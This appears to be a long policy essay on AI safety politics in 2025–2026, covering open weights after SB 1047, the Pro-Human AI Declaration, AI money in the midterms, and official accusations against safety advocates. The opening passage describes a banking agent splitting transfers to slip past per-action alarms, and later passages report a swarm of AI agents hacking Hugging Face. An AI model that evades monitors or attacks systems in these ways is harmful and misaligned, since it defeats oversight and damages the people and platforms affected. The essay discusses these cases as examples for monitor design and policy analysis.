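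The work on agents, which are AI systems that take actions for their users, comes closest to safety advocates' concerns. In one example, a banking agent makes three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning, avoiding the alarm that a single $30,000 transfer would trigger. A safeguard that checks each action separately would miss the pattern, so François and colleagues want monitors that follow a whole sequence of actions. Safety researchers who fear that an AI system could pursue a harmful plan through innocent-looking steps need much the same kind of monitor.

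Unlike them, the meeting focused mainly on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and left advanced attacks by experts for later. François and colleagues argue that the debate over openness has focused too much on people who intend harm and has overlooked well-meaning developers who deploy AI badly. They also say safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and monitoring. This is a sensible way to make a hospital's chatbot safer, but a filter doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model without it, the case safety advocates worry about most.

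The meeting's catalogue of tools shows some cooperation between the two communities, despite the empty seats. It includes HarmBench, a set of tests for whether models refuse harmful requests, and a method for making an open model's safeguards harder to remove. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was the bill's leading technical advocate, helped develop both. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who attended the meeting, worked with him on the second. If the method became reliable, companies could publish weights without giving up every safeguard, and the two sides would have much less to disagree about.

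### Open weights since SB 1047

After the veto, Ball proposed splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on one at a time. Astral Codex Ten was sceptical because supporters had already weakened the bill a good deal and, in the blog's view, the big technology companies had ignored the concessions and lied about its contents. The blog asked for evidence that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker version.

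California's next law was close to what Ball had suggested. Newsom appointed a working group whose leaders included Li, who had criticized the supposed kill switch, and its final report came out in June 2025. Wiener's office presented SB 53, the senator's second attempt, as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no duty of care over modified copies, so a company can comply and still publish its weights. Some business groups still objected, confirming the blog's doubt that concessions would satisfy everyone, but Newsom signed the bill this time.

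SB 53 does not settle the original dispute. The public can read how a company assesses catastrophic risk, but the company still decides whether a model is too dangerous to publish. A safety advocate may want the state to forbid release when a model fails certain tests. An open-source developer could reasonably insist that the state name those tests in advance, let independent evaluators run them, and hold closed models to the same standard. Democrats on the US House science committee gave a reason for caution in 2024, when they warned that the standards and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 were "significantly underdeveloped".

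In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the best-known platform for sharing open models. Open-source developers can fairly say that OpenAI's private weights did not protect them. Safety advocates can answer that OpenAI could at least shut down its own agents, whereas nobody could shut down thousands of private copies of an open model.

More shared safety tools are also available for open models. Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, which builds free online safety tools, including ones that detect images of child abuse. This work is valuable, but it has more to do with moderating content than with preventing catastrophes. Safety groups and open-model developers could work together more directly on making safeguards hard to remove. Safety researchers know which abilities they most want to keep from attackers, and open-model developers would quickly find out whether the safeguards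 made a model worse at other tasks.

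## Broad coalitions and election campaigns in 2026

In late January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel to agree on principles for AI. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited participants, and the institute published the result in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

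### Writing the declaration

The institute took a very different approach from the one it took with its 2023 pause letter, which cited Timnit Gebru's paper for a claim she rejected. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), describes several drafting workshops before the New Orleans meeting, where the partners ratified the text. At least 94% of those present approved each position. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT couldn't attend but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

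The partners had a real say in the principles, but the Future of Life Institute led the work. It hosted the meeting, and its event page lists a dozen of its own staff among the participants. It wrote the preamble itself and ran the publicity, launching an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states.

In the preamble, the institute criticises "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. AI safety began among people with similar hopes, so the institute was distancing itself from part of the field's history. This probably helped with the churches, and it partly answers ethics researchers who object to the movement's origins.

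Nobody from the AI industry received an invitation. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because the companies' views had always ended up dominating similar events. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the institute's 2017 principles. Leaving the companies out seems compatible with pluralism because they had plenty of other chances to be heard. They had about 40 places at the Bletchley summit, where unions had none.

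### Whose concerns the principles reflect

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles in five themes. The participants agreed not to reveal who had said what, so outsiders can only use the groups' earlier campaigns to infer who wanted each principle.

| Theme | Number | Examples | Likely main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | Safety advocates |
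| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies or bailouts; shared prosperity | Unions and progressives |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting children's attachment to chatbots; defense of family and faith communities | Parents, teachers and religious groups |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Control over personal data; freedom of speech and religion; no legal personhood for AI | Privacy campaigners and conservatives |
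| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Liability for developers; independent safety standards | Consumer groups and safety advocates |

The first theme is devoted to safety advocates' concerns, which also appear in a few other places, such as a principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options. Most of the rest covers issues that a group worried only about extinction would not have needed to mention. One principle appeals to two sets of partners because it calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for either prohibited products aimed at children or catastrophic harm. A bereaved parent and a researcher who fears superintelligence can support it for different reasons, which makes it what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

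AI ethics researchers got less from the 33 principles, none of which mentions bias or discrimination. In July, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing and "disparate impact" liability, which lets people challenge a practice that harms one group more than others even if the harm is unintentional. Some of the conservatives in New Orleans would probably have rejected that. Unions also got less than they ask for on their own. Under one principle, decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, but none of the principles mentions collective bargaining.

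Open-source developers would like the principle against monopolies. They would be warier of the principle that operators of powerful AI systems must be able to shut them down promptly, because it does not exempt copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators had to write that exemption into California's SB 1047 and then clarify it.

The list of endorsers has the same gaps. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, though the Future of Life Institute at first told reporters that it had. Individual endorsers include the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and President Obama's former national security adviser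 Susan Rice. Meredith Whittaker also endorsed it, three years after her angry reply to Geoffrey Hinton. But AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among the 42 organisations, and neither are Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Some smaller groups interested in AI ethics did sign, such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy. On the whole, the Future of Life Institute had more success with religious conservatives than with the leading organisations in the two fields that safety advocates had quarrelled with most.

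Parts of the declaration are specific enough to become law, such as labels for AI-generated content and a requirement that companies test, before release, whether their chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Others, such as the principle that AI must be trustworthy, are as vague as the agreements that Stix and Maas warned against. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so none has to defend any particular one. The declaration does not address China or whether federal law should override state AI laws, a question Congress was about to debate.

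Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters, found large majorities for the principles. The most popular, that humanity must remain in control of AI, had 83% support. However, respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and few people would pick the opposite of that one. The poll is good evidence that the principles don't divide the parties, but weaker evidence that voters would accept higher prices or slower progress to put them into practice.

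### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body, has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The Future of Life Institute holds one of the five seats on its steering committee, and the others belong to the Montreal research institute Mila, Omidyar, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty. The Future of Life Institute therefore shares control more formally here than it did over the declaration, although no union or church has a seat. The coalition wants to coordinate AI policy across states and countries, work with governments other than those of the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The last aim could give open-source developers a reason to take part.

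On 15 September the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists the advertised speakers, who included Weingarten and other labor leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears.

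Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He called Trump's ignorance of the subject embarrassing and asked him to negotiate a treaty with Chinese president Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, agreed with Sanders about the technology industry's "oligarchs" but wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

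The disagreement about China is serious for safety advocates who want a pause. Many people oppose an American pause because they expect China to carry on, as Hinton did in 2023. Sanders's treaty would address that objection, but it needs Chinese cooperation, which is harder to get while the United States is cutting China off from American technology. The two men could still campaign together for independent testing of American models, because testing can start without a treaty or a quarantine.

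### The case for unlikely partners

Weingarten told Nguyen that the AFT could have pressed lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that they would worry more if they heard the same demand from several unions, religious organisations and people in the other party. Partners who disagree about most things are also more convincing when they agree. A conservative who would ignore an AI researcher in Berkeley may listen to Bannon, an example of what Bristow and colleagues call a "surprising validator".

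Safety advocates also need support from both parties to pass a federal law. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Trump can still veto their bills, and an alliance limited to progressives would have little influence on him or on the Republicans whose votes could override a veto.

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended the New Orleans meeting, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their politics. The comparison explains why the group agreed so quickly. It fits less well once the partners have to write laws, because Sanders and Bannon do not share a single goal the way people with poisoned water do.

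### The case against them

A coalition partner may use a law they all supported for a purpose the others oppose. A reporter for Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, raised this problem after attending a March town hall in Manhattan organised by Humans First, a new group opposed to big AI companies. Nearly everyone in the audience was worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill on children's use of chatbots that would probably make adults prove their age with identity documents. The reporter also noted that Republican officials would enforce many of the laws such alliances produce, and that the left would have little say in how. Blackburn, for example, had strongly implied that her Kids Online Safety Act was meant to limit what children could read about being transgender.

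When a law concerns what people may read or say, progressives have good reason to worry that officials could use it against transgender teenagers. They have less reason to worry about a law that requires companies to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since the results would be hard to use that way. A safety group that wants partners on both sides would do well to stick to testing laws, though it would then have less to offer parents' groups.

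Humans First also shows how hard it is to keep the left and right in one organisation. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, and the organisers who spoke in Manhattan all had left-wing backgrounds. A month later it became a group for "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the joint effort had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the left and right use different language and work in different ways (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026)). She is the clearest example of an AI safeguards advocate giving up on such an alliance, and her reasons concerned how people campaign more than what they want. In May her group sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon, asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved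 before release. Many progressives want much the same thing, so the two sides may do better asking for it separately.

The group's origins led to accusations that it was borrowing other people's reputations. A conservative publisher claimed that someone had packaged a regulatory program to sell to the right, and some Trump allies wondered whether Humans First was "astroturf", a campaign by rich donors posing as a popular movement. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had once helped fund the Center for AI Safety. An organiser had told Spitfire News about the link when asked. That answer was honest, but a safety organisation that starts a grassroots group should disclose its role before anyone asks, because the group's new members will have to answer for it.

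Several safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sent people to New Orleans but are not among the declaration's 42 listed endorsers. These three still appear open to broad alliances. ARI belongs to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, and in September all three organisations, or their leaders, signed a letter to the Senate alongside progressives and conservatives.

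The alliance could also alienate the technology industry. Executives are unlikely to warm to people who call them oligarchs and propose criminal penalties for them. David Sacks, then one of the White House's leading advisers on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. But the industry's employees do not all side with their bosses. In the autumn OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from a pro-industry political committee after pressure from tech workers. Safety advocates need such people as whistleblowers, so they should criticise executives' decisions, not everyone who works for them.

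### Threatening to oppose a candidate

On 7 October, four weeks before the midterm elections, the group Guardrails Action wrote to politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. The Alliance is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, describes it as a $5 million venture by tech workers and unions. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC, had backed all three candidates, according to Curi (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance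 launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

Only one candidate can win a seat, but an accurate advertisement about how a candidate would vote on AI is not a zero-sum tactic, because it also gives voters information they may want. Guardrails Action's warning was conditional, so a politician could avoid the opposition by supporting regulation. This is close to what Axelrod meant by being provocable. Gomez had also had some notice, because in April Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), a letter also signed by child-safety, disability rights and AI safety groups, had asked him and other Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement.

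In October, the Guardrails groups targeted only politicians and an opposing committee that had far more money than they did. Trying to persuade voters or donors that open-source developers as a whole were dangerous, or that ethics researchers were frauds, would be different, because those people are not running for office and could not end the attack by changing a vote.

The attacks on Alex Bores came closer to being unfair. Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to Spitfire News, a co-founder of the data company Palantir helped pay for advertisements accusing Bores of profiting from the company's surveillance technology. Bores had worked at Palantir and said he quit over its work for the immigration authorities. Voters may fairly ask about a candidate's old job, but the Palantir donors were trying to discredit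 him with progressive voters because they disliked his position on AI, not because they objected to the company's technology.

Safety advocates should hold their own side's funding to the standard they apply to their opponents'. Guardrails Alliance criticises Leading the Future for taking industry money, but Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, the largest network of committees on the pro-safety side. At its Manhattan town hall, Humans First promoted a pledge to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, and their major investors. A candidate who signed the pledge could hardly welcome Public First's help. Groups that use "industry money" to mean only the other side's donors will eventually embarrass themselves.

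### What the money achieved

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and has raised over $140 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

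The largest contest was Bores's Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and the pro-safety group Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose his policies.

In the November general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network put most of its other general election money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains why spending on safe seats can look more successful than it is. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already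 the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An earlier tally, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), found that crypto and AI committees had backed the loser in nine of the first twelve competitive general election races to be called. About two thirds of that money came from crypto, though, so the result is weaker evidence about AI spending.

The elections were not a clear victory for pro-safety donors either. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, which suggests that the swing to the Democrats mattered more than advertisements about AI. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. They were plainly unhappy with the industry, but opposing a data center because of electricity bills does not imply support for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

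*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's committees changed their tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This fits Leicht's warning that concentrated and visible money galvanises opponents. Public First's $15 million for one candidate was also concentrated and visible.

### Whether the partners stayed together in Congress

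The partners agreed most firmly that Congress should not take away the states' power to regulate AI. In June, Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service employees' union SEIU, against a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws. The civil rights groups made the same demand in July. On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish its planned AI framework (ARI, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, 2026).

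A week later, the day after the Washington assembly, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states may exceed. They called the risks from the most advanced systems catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety's action fund. Three years earlier, many civil society groups had complained that such language distracted from real harms.

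Safety advocates got most of what they wanted in this letter, and their partners got less. The letter lists protections for whistleblowers and for children who use chatbots only as other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not as part of the minimum the signatories insist on. It does not mention discrimination or jobs. No union signed it, although labor leaders had been due to speak at the assembly the day before. Only eight of the 20 organisations are listed as endorsers of the declaration. Unions had joined the letter to Congress about workers, and civil rights groups had written about bias, so by the autumn the broad alliance was working mostly as several smaller, overlapping ones. Common Cause and Public Citizen did more than most to connect them by signing the declaration, the June letter and the September letter.

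Some partners went further and adopted the safety agenda themselves. Design It For Us, a youth group known for campaigning against harmful social media, launched a petition, *Tell Congress*, calling for safety standards, auditors inside AI companies and the power to block dangerous models, all before 2027. Safety advocates have not campaigned as visibly for bias testing or collective bargaining.

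Politicians who want to break up the alliance could offer one partner what it wants most in return for accepting a law that overrides state AI laws. Parents are the obvious target, because a child-safety law is popular in both parties. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi before the assembly that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for a bad AI law.

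## Whether accusations of arrogance and exclusion cost political standing

By December 2026 safety advocates and their new partners had not won a federal AI law. One possible reason, based on Ngo's argument about backlash, is that officials had come to see safety advocates as arrogant or as a closed circle and had stopped listening. That explanation could fit any movement that loses, so it is worth checking against particular decisions.

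### How to recognise a loss of standing

A movement has political standing if officials, voters and other groups treat it as a credible and legitimate participant. Some signs are easy to check, such as whether officials meet its members and put its subjects on agendas, whether legislatures pass laws it supports, and whether other groups sign letters with it. Public trust also matters but is harder to measure. Some of these signs can appear without others. In September 2026, 20 organisations signed a letter calling AI's risks "plausibly existential", but Congress still passed no legislation.

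An accusation probably lowered a movement's political standing if the person who decided against the movement repeated the accusation, the decision followed reasonably soon, and nothing else explains the decision better. California's SB 1047 does not meet these conditions. Kohler and Klaus record that opponents called the bill's basis alarmist fantasy, but Governor Newsom called the bill well-intentioned when he vetoed it.

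The test can be wrong in both directions. An official who has already decided to help an industry may call its critics arrogant because that sounds better than the real reason. Another may stop inviting people she finds insufferable and never tell anyone why.

It also matters which accusation an official repeats. Saying that safety advocates look down on people, or shut them out, is different from saying that their fears are imaginary or that they want rules that would benefit companies they are close to. (Some critics also allege covert influence in Washington, which is a separate charge.)

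### Paris, 2025

In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a safety researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just playing it down. Companies presented their safety plans in hotels around the city, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley summit, took place in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had also dismissed existential risks as science fiction.

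Safety advocates plainly lost their place on the agenda, and the person in charge repeated a criticism of them. But her criticism was that the danger they warned about was imaginary, and she could have made the same criticism of a humble movement.

The charge of exclusion fits a little better. France widened the event to 100 countries and added days of scientific and cultural activities, so it may have been responding to complaints like the one in the TUC's letter about Bletchley. If so, the people who complained should have gained something, but Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of present harms was "notably muted" too. He also cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had insisted the summit's statement leave out existential risk, AI's effects on the environment and the United Nations.

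Money explains more. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund. Mistral, France's leading AI company, has a former French digital minister among its founders. French scepticism also predates the summit. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a report in which a government commission, led by the summit's organiser, largely dismissed the risks as hype and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers to entry, which would mostly protect big American companies. A country trying to catch up with those companies has reason to dislike rules that they can afford but its own start-ups can't, whatever tone safety advocates take.

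A new US administration had also taken office three weeks before the summit. Vice President Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, officials should ask whom the regulations would benefit (Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). He was accusing incumbents of self-interest, and his government opposed most regulation anyway. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European caution in general.

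MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, makes the best case that safety advocates' reputation hurt them. He argues that after the 2023 letters, policymakers were embarrassed to be seen endorsing science fiction but afraid to dismiss it completely, so they adopted the elastic term "AI safety". In his account, the term let them work on cyberattacks and disinformation while keeping the "AI doomers" quiet, and the Paris summit gave them a chance to stop pretending. This is plausible and consistent with Bouverot's remark, but MacCarthy does not name an official who admitted to being embarrassed. He also wanted governments to keep testing models, including for bias.

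Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that he and other safety advocates misjudged how quickly politics was changing. They had expected France to respect the process that Bletchley started. He also argues that trying to combine extreme risks, diversity and social harms in one summit would be a mistake, because it would worsen tensions between the communities and produce watered-down results for all of them. He prefers separate talks on the most advanced models, partly because the American government would find a narrow subject less threatening. Separate talks may well lead to an agreement faster, but the TUC and its allies objected to this kind of small meeting of technical and security experts in 2023.

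CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many civil society organisations were enthusiastic after the Bletchley summit but extremely disappointed by the Paris one. The change of agenda in Paris therefore doesn't show that civil society had turned against safety advocates.

### Delhi, 2026

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its slogan translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) says this focus on inclusive growth directly challenged the "narrow agendas" of earlier summits. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) welcomed the move away from "a handful of elite capitals" and called India's emphasis on health, farming and education a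 useful corrective to talk narrowly focused on existential risk or corporate competition.

Exclusion is a stronger explanation here than in Paris. People in poorer countries had good reason to feel that a few rich governments had chosen the subject without them. But these are commentators' views, and India had reasons of its own. An Indian government was likely to emphasise development in any case, and the summit brought investment pledges of $200 billion or more. The United States used the summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings (2026).

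The groups that had criticised safety advocates did not replace them. In another analysis, Brookings describes Delhi as continuing the shift from governance and safety to innovation that began in Paris, and says that AI ethics and AI safety groups both met at events outside the main programme. The AI Now Institute has little reason to spare safety advocates from criticism, but it describes each summit as a struggle between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry. Resentment at having been left out probably made Delhi's agenda more popular, but is unlikely to have determined it.

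### Two governments drop the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with Anthropic, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

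Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "brings us into line with public expectations" of such a body. This comes closer than any other official statement about the renaming to supporting MacCarthy, who thought the government wanted the institute's image to match its actual work. But Kyle may only have meant that people expect a government laboratory to deal with weapons and crime. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said that Britain must not ignore them. He would be unlikely to have volunteered that warning if he thought the fear of losing control was an embarrassment.

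SC Magazine UK links the new name to Britain's change of government, but Labour had already been in office for seven months when the name changed. The timing better fits the American change of government and Labour's push for economic growth.

People who worked on bias lost most from the British decision. The government kept the subjects that safety advocates care about most, but the country's best-known AI testing body would no longer concentrate on discrimination, which ethics researchers care about. Kyle's department did keep other programmes on discrimination. In its statement on the change, the AI Now Institute objected to the testing body's partnership with a defence laboratory. Safety advocates could have shown ethics researchers good faith by protesting on their behalf.

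The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). This was an accusation of bad faith from the person who made the decision. But "censorship" sounds more like the conservative complaint about rules on bias and misinformation than one about warnings of extinction. Lutnick was also reshaping something the Biden administration had created, as Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) points out, and new administrations often do that even when no one has been arrogant.

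The renamed centre still tests models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support. His organisation had reason to be upbeat, but the centre's duties largely support his view. The centre was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which few safety advocates would have asked for. In less than four months, two governments had dropped the word "safety", which had become a political liability, and kept most of the testing.

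### Fearmongering, capture and arrogance

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to suit themselves. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

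The timing counts against the idea that this accusation caused a loss. Sacks made the accusation two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, a safety bill that Anthropic had supported, so he seems to have been reacting to a victory for safety advocates. As a venture capitalist in an administration that wanted fewer state rules, he also had reasons to oppose the law whatever he thought of its supporters.

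Part of Sacks's case doesn't depend on anyone's motives. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed audits and government powers over frontier models in November 2026, Sacks replied that these were fixed costs, which big laboratories with one family of models could absorb but makers of many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those people can download and modify. Exempting small developers would answer Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt models that worry some of the people he was arguing with.

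In September, Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return. He preferred to discipline companies through product liability rather than government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

People on the left share his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers still want regulation, but they distrust the companies' role in designing it, and some of that distrust will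 extend to safety groups whose donors invested in those companies.

In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose without restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company had asked for two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, another Pentagon official accused Amodei of having a "God-complex", and Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's tools across the government.

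The dispute over access explains Anthropic's heavy punishment better than its alleged arrogance does, even though Hegseth accused the company of arrogance immediately before imposing the penalty. Fortune (2026) reported beforehand that Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to give the Pentagon unrestricted access or face a blacklist. Any company would presumably have kept its contracts by agreeing and lost them by refusing, however officials viewed its manner. Anthropic's association with effective altruism gave Hegseth a convenient insult and may have made his decision easier to justify to Trump's supporters.

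Anthropic's conduct probably mattered more in the autumn. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October, and one of them complained to Axios that "they were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that included federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy it had broadly opposed, and a senior policy official later retreated from parts of the bill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports growing distrust in Washington as a result.

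This episode meets the test better than any of the others, since officials gave the conduct as their reason and the distrust followed within weeks. However, they were complaining about a company's lack of candour. Most of the politicians Curi quotes were also criticising industry. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, called the AI industry out of touch with everyday Americans, and Senator Bernie Moreno complained of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". A small safety group that had never met either senator might still lose standing because of Amodei's reputation, since politicians who hear about catastrophe mostly from chief executives may not distinguish safety groups from them.

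### What polls can measure

Polls about AI are a poor guide to the reputation of safety advocates. Curi mentions an ABC News and Ipsos poll in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society. Both that poll and the Future of Life Institute's poll on its principles measured views of the technology. A voter can want strict rules even if she dislikes the institute or has never heard of it.

The evidence on officials and researchers is also limited. Curi quotes a handful of lawmakers and unnamed sources, who may not be typical. Bo and colleagues' survey asked researchers about AI's harms, not what they thought of each other.

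An experiment could measure the effect of reputation more directly by describing the same audit law to everyone and changing only who proposes it. Suppose 1,000 voters read that a safety group wrote the law and another 1,000 read that a union did. If support was near 55%, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance, and would give a rough estimate of how much support the law loses when it carries the safety group's name. Repeating the experiment with "a group funded by early investors in Anthropic" would show whether financial ties reduce support more than perceived arrogance does.

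### The gains of 2026

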